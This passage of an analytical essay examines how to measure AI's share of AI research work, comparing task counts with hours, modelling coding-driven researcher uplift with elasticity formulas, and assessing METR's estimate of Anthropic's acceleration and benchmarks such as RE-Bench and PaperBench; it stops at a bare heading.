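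Google's 11.9% and Anthropic's 26% can't show which company has automated more, because Google's figure covers code while Anthropic's covers research and development as a whole. The companies also define "autonomous" differently. On Anthropic's scale it means that the person does little or nothing, and Anthropic found no work at that level. Some of the changes in Google's 11.9% might only reach "leads" on that scale, because a person still described the task and could give a further instruction.

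The number of code changes is also a poor measure of hours worked, because a change can be anything from a spelling correction to a new way of splitting a model across thousands of processors. If AI makes it easy to submit small changes, there will be more of them, and the share of changes that are automated will rise even if people spend as long as before on the difficult ones.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded in October that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components with people still involved. A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, in an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here includes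 AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so it can cover the 79.4% of changes with heavy human involvement as well as the 11.9%. This broad meaning resolves only some of the conflict, because a major factor in the lab's progress should have made at least some difference to its pace. Outsiders can't compare the two statements precisely because neither "major" nor "significant" comes with a number.

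### A job with ten tasks

A small invented job shows how far a share of tasks can be from a share of hours. A researcher works 40 hours a week on these ten tasks:

| Task | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Writing and debugging experiment code | 16 |
| Interpreting results | 8 |
| Meetings | 6 |
| Choosing the next experiment | 4 |
| Drawing charts | 1.5 |
| Finding earlier papers | 1.5 |
| Converting data files | 1 |
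| Updating documentation | 1 |
| Submitting jobs to the cluster | 0.5 |
| Writing a weekly progress note | 0.5 |

If AI leads the six tasks at the bottom of the list, it leads 60% of the tasks, but those took only six hours, or 15% of the week. If it instead leads only the first task, it leads 10% of the tasks, but that task took 40% of the hours. Counting tasks would make the first AI system look six times as useful as the second, even though the tasks it leads took less than half as many hours.

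The gap has a simple formula. Let $a_i$ be 1 if AI leads task $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i$ be the hours it takes. Then

$$\frac{\sum a_i h_i}{\sum h_i} = \bar{a} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a, h)}{\bar{h}},$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the share of tasks that AI leads and $\bar{h}$ the average hours per task. The two shares are equal only if the tasks that AI leads take as long, on average, as the others. For the six small tasks the last term is −0.45, and for coding it is +0.30.

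At a real AI company, a count of the tasks AI does could overstate or understate the hours of work it takes over. Anthropic found in its Economic Index that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. If AI mainly takes over short tasks, the count will overstate the hours, although a short task can fill a lot of the week if people do it often. Coding and debugging, which Owen's interviewees described as slow, are where AI has made the most progress, so the count could easily understate the hours at a company with many research engineers.

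The count also depends on how finely the list divides the work. Splitting "writing and debugging experiment code" into five tasks gives the job 14 tasks. An AI system that leads all the coding then leads 36% of the tasks instead of 10%, while the one that handles the six small tasks drops from 60% to 43%, even though researchers spend their time the same way. Epoch AI's rule splits taste-related work finely, which gives judgement more entries than its hours alone would justify. An unweighted average over Epoch AI's list would therefore tend to give too much weight to work that takes little time and that AI may automate late. Anthropic's tree could have a different bias, depending on which tasks people and agents write about most.

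Adding hours to the list solves this problem, but the hours change once AI leads a task. Suppose a researcher who spent 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code hands the coding to an agent, and now spends four hours instructing it and checking the result. The other 12 hours go to more experiments. AI now leads work that took 40% of the old week but takes only 10% of the new one. The more time a tool saves, the smaller its share looks when measured in current hours. A company that wants to track automation over several years would have to keep using the hours from a fixed starting date, or publish results based on both the original and current hours.

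Neither version measures the time saved. In this example the researcher saved 12 hours, or 30% of the week, because the agent still needed four hours of attention. AI could be in the lead on a task and save no time if checking its work takes as long as doing the task by hand.

### Who decides the rating

Denain, Kwon and Ho call their ratings "quite subjective". They give examples for each level, ask researchers for corrections, and suggest that companies could use internal benchmarks instead of opinions. Benchmarks would make the ratings easier to repeat, but they would measure what AI can do in a test, while the scale rates what it does at work. A company may have a model that can lead a task and still have people do it, because an error would be too expensive or because nobody has set up the access the model needs.

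The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is the hardest to judge, and it decides Anthropic's headline figure. Suppose Claude completes an experiment from a short request, but the researcher stops it twice and changes the test data once. Under the definitions, one rater could reasonably call this close direction, and another could reasonably call it supervision with some corrections.

With Claude as the rater, Anthropic can judge hundreds of entries by one standard, which would be hard with busy researchers who each know only part of the work. But Claude may misjudge its own contribution. An agent's commands are all recorded in detail, while people's thinking often goes unrecorded, so a rater that relies on written records could give people too little credit. A separate Claude model makes the final judgement, which helps guard against careless mistakes in the first stage, but both models may miss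 the same things, and the second depends on evidence the first gathered.

The size of such errors matters. Suppose Claude really led 19% of the work in August and another 71% was collaborative. If the rater wrongly rated a tenth of the collaborative tasks as level 4 and made no other mistakes, the reported share led by Claude would be 26%.

Anthropic reported that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February. If about 90% of the work was collaborative then too, the same error rate would have produced a figure of about 9% even if Claude led nothing. So if the same rating procedure produced the February and August figures, the rater must have misclassified collaborative tasks as led by Claude less often in February. The error rate could still have risen by August, since collaboration with a more capable agent looks more like supervision and leaves more cases near the boundary.

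Anthropic could check Claude's ratings by drawing 300 of the sampled tasks at random and asking the staff who did them to rate AI's contribution, without showing them Claude's ratings. If staff put 26% of the tasks at level 4 or above, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. Staff may also misjudge AI's contribution, as the developers in METR's trial did, but they know about the thinking that left no record. Anthropic could use disagreements between staff and Claude to find where the definitions need work.

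Anthropic says it will embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who will monitor measures like these with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR's assessment in autumn 2026 is a step towards this, but it mainly estimates how fast Anthropic's models improve on well-defined tasks. That estimate is about twice the earlier pace, though Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models. Both figures are consistent with AI doing more of the research, but they cannot confirm that Claude leads 26% of it, because many different shares are compatible with the same pace.

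Outside checks would matter more if governments or companies began to use the index to limit AI development. Wheatley reports that Anthropic published the measures days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, and that they add detail to his plan. A company required to stay below a certain level of automation could add a brief human approval to each stage of a task and argue that its AI now collaborated instead of leading, though the work itself might hardly change. Anthropic describes computing power, another of its three measures, as among the most verifiable inputs to research. Outsiders would find it much harder to verify who led a task.

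### Tasks that are not on the list

A list of what people do today can go out of date because new tasks appear or old ones disappear. Epoch AI gives the example of a task that may disappear, writing a memo to summarise the main findings, which AI systems might not need if they can share information with one another in other ways. If the memo stayed on the list, it would then count as an unautomated task even though nobody had to do it.

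New tasks cause the opposite error. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems reviews what agents have already done and, according to 凤凰网, marks about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. About 50 of the most urgent go to people. This work exists only because the company uses so many agents, so a task list from 2023 wouldn't have included it. Anthropic's employees also build tools for managing agents, which is another new task. If researchers hand all ten tasks in the invented job to AI and spend 40 hours a week supervising it, an old list would show the job as fully automated even though they still work full time.

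Denain, Kwon and Ho accept this objection. They expect to add tasks and repeat the ratings as AI improves, and acknowledge that AI systems might eventually make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which would require changing the whole structure of the list. They argue that the list should be one source of evidence among several, and that it can at least show people which parts of research their existing measurements leave out.

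Anthropic's method partly solves this problem because it takes tasks from recent records, so work that began in June 2026 could appear in a sample from July. But if the company draws a new sample each time, a change in its index will combine changes in how many of the old tasks Claude leads with the effect of people starting new tasks. Suppose Claude goes from leading 26 of 100 tasks to leading 40, while the staff take on 50 new tasks that they do mostly themselves. The index would rise to 40% on the old list, but only to 27% with the new tasks included. Statisticians who measure prices have a similar problem when people start buying different goods, and they often calculate the index with both the old and the new basket. Anthropic could do the same with its task lists.

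## From the share of time spent coding to an estimate of faster research

Suppose a researcher spends a share $s$ of the week coding, and an AI system then does all of it instantly. If each experiment still needs as many hours of planning, meetings and reading results as before, the researcher's output rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

A researcher who codes for 20 hours of a 40-hour week and finishes one experiment a week could finish two if coding took no time, because each experiment would still need 20 hours of other work. If coding takes a fifth of the week, each experiment still needs 32 hours of other work, so the researcher could work at most 1.25 times as fast. Microsoft's developers spent 11% of their time coding new features, which gives a limit of 1.12.

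If coding becomes $A$ times as fast instead of taking no time, research speeds up by a factor of $1/(1-s+s/A)$, where $s$ is the share of time spent coding. For a researcher who codes half the time, an eightfold speed-up in coding gives a factor of 1.78, and a hundredfold speed-up gives only 1.98.

### When researchers can change the mix

These limits rest on the assumption that research needs code and everything else in fixed proportions, but people work differently when code is quick to write. Ines, the research engineer in the earlier examples, might once have spent an afternoon deciding how similar two web pages must be to count as duplicates. With an agent, she can build ten versions of the program with different cut-offs and keep the best. The extra code replaces some of her thinking, so she can gain more than the fixed-proportions limit allows.

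The elasticity of substitution, $e$, measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. At $e = 0$, extra code is useless without more of all other kinds of work, like a left shoe without a right one. The higher $e$ is, the more easily code can replace other work.

In a July note on METR's website, Kwa (2026) used this idea to estimate researcher uplift at Anthropic from the amount of code its staff produce. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply what a researcher produces in a given working time. An uplift of 3 means that AI helps as much as working three times as fast at everything, including thinking and talking.

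Kwa starts from a formula that economists often use for output with two inputs:

$$Y = \left[s\,C^{\rho} + (1-s)\,O^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{e-1}{e}.$$

Here $C$ is the amount of code and $O$ the amount of other work, each relative to its level before AI. Kwa assumes that AI speeds up only the coding, and that researchers always divide their time in the way that produces the most research. Working out the best division of time gives an uplift of

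$$U = \left[s\,A^{e-1} + 1 - s\right]^{1/(e-1)}.$$

At $e = 0$ this is the fixed-proportions result again.

Outsiders can't see $A$, the speed-up per hour of coding, but Anthropic publishes how much code its staff produce. The two differ because people change how long they spend coding. In the formula, coding's share of the week goes from $s$ to $s\,(A/U)^{e-1}$. The ratio of new to old code output is the speed-up multiplied by the change in hours:

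$$M = A \times \left(\frac{A}{U}\right)^{e-1} = A^{e}\,U^{1-e}.$$

When $e = 1$, coding keeps its old share of the week, so $M = A$ and the uplift is $U = M^{s}$. A researcher who still spends half the week coding but now produces eight times as much code would have an uplift of $\sqrt{8}$, about 2.8.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as they used to. One passage of Anthropic's article compares this with 2024 and another with 2021–2025, while Kwa uses 2021–2024. The choice of baseline makes little difference, since output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and only began to climb in 2025.

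With $M = 8$ and $s = 0.5$, the formulas give:

| Elasticity $e$ | Coding speed-up $A$ | Coding's share of time now | Uplift $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

The three rows describe very different working weeks with almost the same uplift. In the first, code can't replace much other work, so researchers have cut their coding from 20 hours a week to seven, which leaves 13 more hours for everything else. They produce eight times as much code in those seven hours as they did in 20, so each hour of coding must be 23 times as productive as before. In the last row, code is a good replacement for other work, and researchers spend 33 hours a week on it. Each hour of coding is less than five times as productive as before.

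The estimate is so steady partly by luck. Near $e = 1$, raising $e$ by one changes the logarithm of $U$ by about

$$s(1-s)\left[\frac{(\ln M)^2}{2} - \ln M\right].$$

The bracket is zero when $\ln M = 2$, or $M \approx 7.4$. Anthropic's 8 happens to be close to that.

Kwa also uses the table to argue against low elasticities. At $e = 0.3$, coding would have to be about 114 times as fast and take only 3.5% of the week, which Kwa considers implausible. At $e = 0$, code output could at most double, because nobody would write more code than they could use in the rest of their work. Kwa concludes that $e$ is probably at least 0.5.

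But this argument depends on researchers not wasting effort. Someone convinced that code can't replace research judgement could accept the eightfold figure and conclude that much of the new code contributes nothing to research. A record of working hours would help settle this, since the three rows imply very different divisions of the working week. Anthropic's staff reported in 2025 that they spent slightly less time on most kinds of task, which fits an elasticity near 1 better than 0.5 or 2. But that was before most of the increase in code, and nobody has published the same breakdown for 2026.

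### How much time coding took before AI

The elasticity hardly affects the result at $M = 8$, but the time share does. Kwa set $s$ at 0.5 because this was "roughly the median of what people I ask find reasonable", acknowledged substantial uncertainty, and said that a fuller analysis should vary it. For $e = 1$, the effect looks like this:

| Coding's share of time before AI | Limit with free coding and fixed proportions | Uplift if $M = 8$ | Uplift if $M = 45$ |
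|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 4.3 | 14 |

Kwa's claim that uplift at Anthropic exceeds 2 therefore holds only if coding took more than a third of the week. If it took 30%, an eightfold rise in code would not raise uplift above 2, even if the new code were as good as the old.

The figure must also use the same definition of coding as the output data. Anthropic counts lines that engineers merge into its codebase, and somebody has usually written, tested, debugged and reviewed a line before it is merged. A share based on a broad definition of coding is therefore a better match than the 11% for new features. The broad shares of 31% for Microsoft's developers and 47% in Meyer and colleagues' study would give uplifts of 1.9 and 2.7. Both groups were software developers, and research scientists may well have coded less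 than they did, and some research engineers more.

Anthropic could not find $s$ by starting a time log now, because the formula uses the share from before AI changed the work. It would have to rely on old records or people's memories of 2024.

Kwa's assumption that AI doesn't speed up anything except coding makes the estimate too low. If other work also became 1.3 times as fast, the uplift at $s = 0.5$ would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. The assumption matters most for people who code little. At $s = 0.2$, the same change would raise the uplift from 1.5 to 1.9.

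### Forty-five times as much code

In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). At that level, the elasticity matters a great deal, even with $s$ fixed at 0.5:

| Elasticity $e$ | Coding speed-up $A$ | Coding's share of time now | Uplift $U$ |
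|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 550 | 4% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 45 | 50% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 23 | 96% | 12.2 |

The uplift is now about 40 times as sensitive to small changes in $e$ around 1 as it was at $M = 8$. With $e = 0.5$, the uplift could only reach 4 even if coding took no time, so more code hardly helps. With $e = 2$, the uplift has no upper limit, and researchers would spend almost all their time coding.

All three weeks are hard to believe. In July, Kwa thought it reasonable that an hour of coding had become less than 23 times as productive. But if coding used to take half the week, even people who now spent the whole week coding would have to work 22.5 times as fast to produce 45 times as much code. Either coding became far faster within a few months, or the average line of code became worth much less.

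The earlier trend gives some reason to suspect the second. Kwa quotes Anthropic's output per person as 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 and 8. The fastest quarterly rise in that series was 2.3-fold, while going from 8 to the filing's 45 is a more than fivefold rise. New models may explain some of this, and so may the way Anthropic counts people. The chart Kwa used shows output per person who contributed code in the previous 12 months, while the filing gives output per engineer. If salespeople and lawyers who occasionally submit code count as contributors but not as engineers, the filing's figure would be higher for the same amount of code. The baseline year can't explain much, since both figures can be read as multiples of the 2024 level.

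Another problem is that the formula overstates a team's gain when it is applied to the average increase in code. Suppose that nine of ten engineers now write three times as much code as before, and the tenth, who runs dozens of agents, writes 53 times as much. The average is eight times as much. At $s = 0.5$ and $e = 1$, the nine each have an uplift of 1.7 and the tenth has 7.3, which averages 2.3. Applying the formula to the average of 8 gives 2.8. The overstatement grows as a few heavy users account for more of the increase.

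### What an extra line is worth

Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Kwa tests several reasons the figure might be too high.

AI may write more lines of code for the same task. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers' code changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI (95% confidence interval). Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value, which would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4. But Kwa also argues that most of Anthropic's code already came from AI when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and newer models don't seem much wordier, so most of the rise from 2.5 to 8 must have another cause. This is a reasonable argument about the later increase, but it doesn't show how much of the earlier rise to 2.5 came from AI using more lines for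 the same work.

AI may also help most with the least important code. Kwa separates low-stakes code, such as a script for drawing a chart, from high-stakes code, such as a change to a large training run. If AI speeds up low-stakes code 22.6 times and high-stakes code only 2.8 times, and coding time was evenly split before AI, people still produce eight times as many lines, but those lines are worth only about 6.2 times as much as the old output because the two kinds of code are poor substitutes for each other. This lowers the uplift from 2.8 to 2.5. When Kwa varies the low-stakes share of coding time from 30% to 90%, the uplift stays between 2.3 and 2.7. Also correcting for longer code lowers it to between 1.8 and 2.1.

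Some new code may do almost nothing for research. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one quick check. In October 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers whose code is 90% AI-written would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code with very low value.

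Kwa replies that such code can't be worthless if people choose sensibly. Suppose an agent lets someone build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken 25 hours by hand. If the person prefers this to spending the hour writing core research code by hand, the dashboard must be worth at least one hour of that work, or 4% of the 25 hours. Few people at METR get more than a 25-fold speed-up on such tasks, so Kwa treats 4% as a rough minimum. This minimum doesn't apply to people who build dashboards for fun, which Kwa lists among the plausible reasons the estimate could be too high.

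Nate Rush of METR, who commented on a draft, agreed that individual researchers might be twice as productive but thought Kwa had drawn too much from a single measure. Rush argued that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long and about half of what remains has very little value, the eightfold increase shrinks to roughly 2.5 times as much real code. That gives an uplift of 1.6 with $s = 0.5$ and $e = 1$, but only 1.2 with $s = 0.2$. Rush also doubted that it was safe to ignore which staff the figure covers.

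Kwa thinks uplift from coding agents is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a central estimate. Rush's corrections are modest, but together they are enough to undo the argument. They would weaken the October figure much less, because at $s = 0.5$ and $e = 1$, uplift falls below 2 only if fewer than four of every 45 lines are worth as much as an old one. However, a sudden jump in output makes it more likely that the value of a line has fallen.

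### When hours reflect value

The formulas also treat coding's share of the hours as its weight in research output. This follows if researchers were already dividing their time as well as possible before AI. If another hour of coding had been worth more than another hour of planning, they would have moved time from planning to coding until an extra hour of either was worth the same.

The comparison applies to the last hour spent on each activity. Ines may plan for two hours of a 40-hour week, and the first hour may save her from wasting the other 39. A weight of 5% for planning can still be right, as long as a third hour of planning would add no more than another hour of coding. The time share is then a good guide to what small changes are worth, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if she stopped planning.

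Researchers can't always move their hours to where they would do the most good. They may have to attend a weekly meeting regardless of its value, or tidy code while waiting for a cluster because nothing else can proceed. Suppose coding took half of their hours before AI, but the last hour of coding was worth only half as much as the last hour of other work. Coding should then have a weight of one third. If researchers keep coding for the same number of hours and $e = 1$, producing eight times as much code gives an uplift of 2, compared with 2.8 under Kwa's assumption.

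When AI does a task, the hours it would once have taken a person are also no longer a reliable measure of its value. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody had thought them worth four years of an engineer's time.

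Asking people directly about the value of their work avoids having to convert from hours. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, who estimated that their work in March 2026 was worth 2 times what it would have been without AI, up from 1.3 times in March 2025. They expected this to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects they had in mind earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. An early look at some respondents' public work also suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

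Experiments with fixed tasks, such as METR's pilot, measure something closer to $A$. In the pilot's one task, a newer model made coding 1.8 times as fast as an older model did. If it did the same for all coding, people who spend half their time coding would have an uplift of 1.3 over the older model at $e = 1$.

### From faster researchers to a faster company

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so a company's progress doesn't speed up as much as its people do. Kwa uses a rule proposed by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of research is proportional to

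$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{computing power})^{0.45}.$$

If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.8 makes research 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of 3.5 doubles its pace. In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling its overall pace of progress. Kwa points out that researchers could still be more than twice as productive.

In its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR addressed the question by measuring how fast the company's models improved (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR rounds this to about twice the earlier pace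 for well-specified tasks, and would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The interval covers only the statistical uncertainty of one analysis, so it is narrower than the range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses. METR gives two possible reasons the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

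Readers of the assessment can examine the index, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for crediting about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. In a private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

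### How much faster the researchers must be

If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, Greenblatt's rule suggests that its researchers must be working 3.5 times as fast, while Cotra arrives at about ten times. The estimates differ mainly because Greenblatt and Cotra make different assumptions about what has doubled.

Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and researchers find better methods. Suppose training compute used to provide 40% of progress and better methods 60%. If the contribution of training compute stays the same, better methods have to arrive about 2.7 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since $0.4 + 0.6 \times 2.7 \approx 2$. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, which allows for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

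Cotra then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding new methods, so labour must rise by the square of the acceleration, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more help each month to keep the same pace. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates that labour must rise roughly tenfold, with a wide margin either way. Cotra notes that this matches informal reports from Anthropic staff of about 12-fold, though these reports have the same weaknesses as the company's earlier staff polls.

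Computing power for experiments may have grown faster too. If computing power and labour both double, Greenblatt's rule gives twice the pace with an uplift of only 2. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers has good reason to buy them more computing power, and that counting this growth reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but training compute is different from the computing power researchers use to test ideas.

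Others question whether the change in pace came from AI assistance at all. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced models trained to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's models show a similar change a year later, which may also have come from reasoning training.

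The shape of the curve doesn't settle the dispute. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a single jump with the first Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone who saw only the public models' scores could argue for a jump without lasting acceleration, but thinks the unreleased models' scores rule this out.

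If METR is right about AI's role, its result is also evidence about how well labour can substitute for computing power. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling driven mostly by labour contradicts the view that a shortage of computing power would stop faster researchers from making much difference. The shortage could still become serious later, as researchers run out of useful work that needs few experiments.

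We can't infer from METR's estimate how much time Anthropic's researchers used to spend coding. If we accept the October figure of 45 and assume $e = 1$ and no extra computing power, Greenblatt's rule implies that research is 1.5 times as fast with a coding share of 20%, 1.9 times with 30%, and 2.8 times with 50%. All three speedups fall within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

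## Do AI benchmarks test the work that fills researchers' hours?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Its score depends on the mix of tasks, just as an estimate of how much faster research could go depends on coding's share of the week. The main benchmarks for AI research consist mostly of coding, debugging and tuning, with little or no choosing of problems, coordinating with colleagues or reviewing their work. Agents also do worse on the tasks that AI companies' own staff give them than on benchmark tasks.

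### RE-Bench: seven engineering problems

*RE-Bench*, a 2024 benchmark by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, compared AI agents with human experts on seven research engineering problems. These included making a training program run faster, writing a faster kernel (a small program that runs on a GPU), and fine-tuning an early language model to answer questions. Each human or AI participant got a starting solution, a machine with one to six powerful GPUs, and a way to check their score as they worked.

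A human attempt lasted eight hours. Of 71 attempts by 61 experts, 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference solutions.

| Total time per problem | Who scored higher in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents, with four times the experts' score |
| 8 hours | The experts, narrowly |
| 32 hours | The experts, with twice the best agent's score |

The last row shows the best result from several attempts that add up to 32 hours, not from one continuous 32-hour attempt. The agents ran on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these scores are out of date, and METR now tests new models on much longer tasks.

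The agents tried new solutions more than ten times as fast as people did. Most of their solutions scored close to zero, but a few were excellent, including kernels that beat those of all nine experts who tried the same problem. Trying many ideas and keeping the best works well when each idea can be scored quickly. Ines, the research engineer in the earlier examples, couldn't have worked this way on her training runs because each took ten hours.

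Owen's interviewees would have classed nearly all of RE-Bench's tasks as engineering, which they described as slow, so RE-Bench tests work that fills many hours. But in the studies of software developers, engineering took less than half of the week, even when defined broadly. If researchers are similar, RE-Bench leaves out more than half of their week. Wijk and colleagues add that RE-Bench's problems are smaller than real ones, with clearer goals and faster feedback.

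### PaperBench: replicating published papers

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to replicate 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference. The agent reads each paper, writes all the code without looking at the original code, and submits a script that has to reproduce the results on a fresh machine. Replicating one paper would take an expert at least several days.

Starace and colleagues worked with an author from each paper to break its replication into small pass-or-fail requirements, 8,316 across all the papers. Some requirements cover whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper's. Each paper's requirements form a tree, and the score at each branch is a weighted average of the scores below it.

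Starace and colleagues set their weights by importance, not difficulty, so the weights don't estimate hours. Suppose a rubric for Ines's experiment gave a weight of 1 to the program that removes duplicates, 1 to the two training runs and 2 to reproducing the difference between the models. An agent that got everything right except the last part would score 50%, even though Ines spent far longer writing the program than reading the comparison.

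The number of requirements doesn't show how many hours the work takes either. One paper has 2,551 of the 11,218 entries in the trees (23%), counting both branches and pass-or-fail requirements, but it makes up only 5% of the final score because each paper counts equally.

In the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and o1 scored 13.2%. When Starace and colleagues stopped o1 from finishing early and told it to work piece by piece, it scored 24.4%. On three of the papers, people with or studying for a machine learning PhD scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while o1 scored 26.6%. The 48 hours included time when experiments ran unattended, so people actively worked for less than that. They could also use AI assistants.

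In a simpler version that scores only the code, o1 reached 43.4%, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark. Much of the difference comes from what each version scores, so o1 looks far more capable of writing research code than of finishing a replication.

The full version of PaperBench gives credit for running experiments, but the agents' final scripts ran for an average of only 5.5 minutes on one GPU, out of an allowed 12 hours. PaperBench also tests close reading of a paper, which RE-Bench doesn't. The question and the experimental design come from the paper, so the agent has to plan only its own work. The agents of 2025 planned badly. None of them worked out how best to use the limited time, and o1 made most of its progress in the first hour.

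### METR's task set of November 2026

METR ranks its tasks by length. A model's time horizon, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it, is the time people typically take for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's original method fits a curve to each model's results, roughly of the form

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $P$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta = 1$, a model with a horizon of 40 hours would succeed at 80% of 10-hour tasks.

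Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with a new task set that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

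The "week" is imprecise because most of the human times in the new set are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how much such uncertainty matters. METR's original analysis averaged only the successful human attempts at a task, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

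A horizon of a week also doesn't mean that AI can do everything a researcher does in a week. METR uses a task's length to measure its difficulty, and a horizon doesn't show how much of anyone's working time such tasks fill. A real week usually consists of many short tasks that depend on one another and on colleagues. Epoch AI makes a similar objection, contrasting fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model with coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code and with no clear criterion for success.

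### What the tests leave out

The published working-time figures come mostly from software developers and professors, so they allow only a rough comparison:

| Activity | RE-Bench | PaperBench | Evidence on working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, debugging and tuning | All seven problems | Writing all the code from scratch | 31–47% of developers' week |
| Running experiments | Runs of under eight hours on one machine | Scripts averaging 5.5 minutes | A substantial job mainly for people who train large models |
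| Choosing a problem | Absent | Absent | Quick, according to Owen's interviewees |
| Reading | Instructions | One paper | About 90 minutes a week for 30 professors |
| Reviewing colleagues' work | Absent | Absent | 5% of developers' week for code review in 2024 |
| Meetings and messages | Absent | Absent | 12–25% of developers' week |

Microsoft's developers spent 17% of their week on meetings and code review, and neither benchmark includes tasks for these activities. Chan and colleagues say that current benchmarks across the field focus mainly on software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue.

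Cost explains some of the gaps. One 12-hour PaperBench attempt by o1, using a single GPU, cost about $400, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. A realistic test of monitoring a large training run would need thousands of GPUs for days, and testers would have to repeat it for every new model.

The other reason is that engineering is easy to check. Grading one PaperBench attempt by hand took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues built an AI judge that costs about $66 per attempt, though it makes more mistakes than an expert would. Timing a program costs almost nothing, which may be why so many tasks involve speeding up code, such as the kernels in RE-Bench and the fine-tuning script in METR's pilot. By contrast, it may take months to find out whether a research question was worth asking.

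Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics. In both fields, developers can check answers automatically and use the results to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards the models for success. A benchmark made up of tasks that can be checked automatically will therefore tend to overstate how well AI does the rest of a researcher's job.

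### One AI system, two scores

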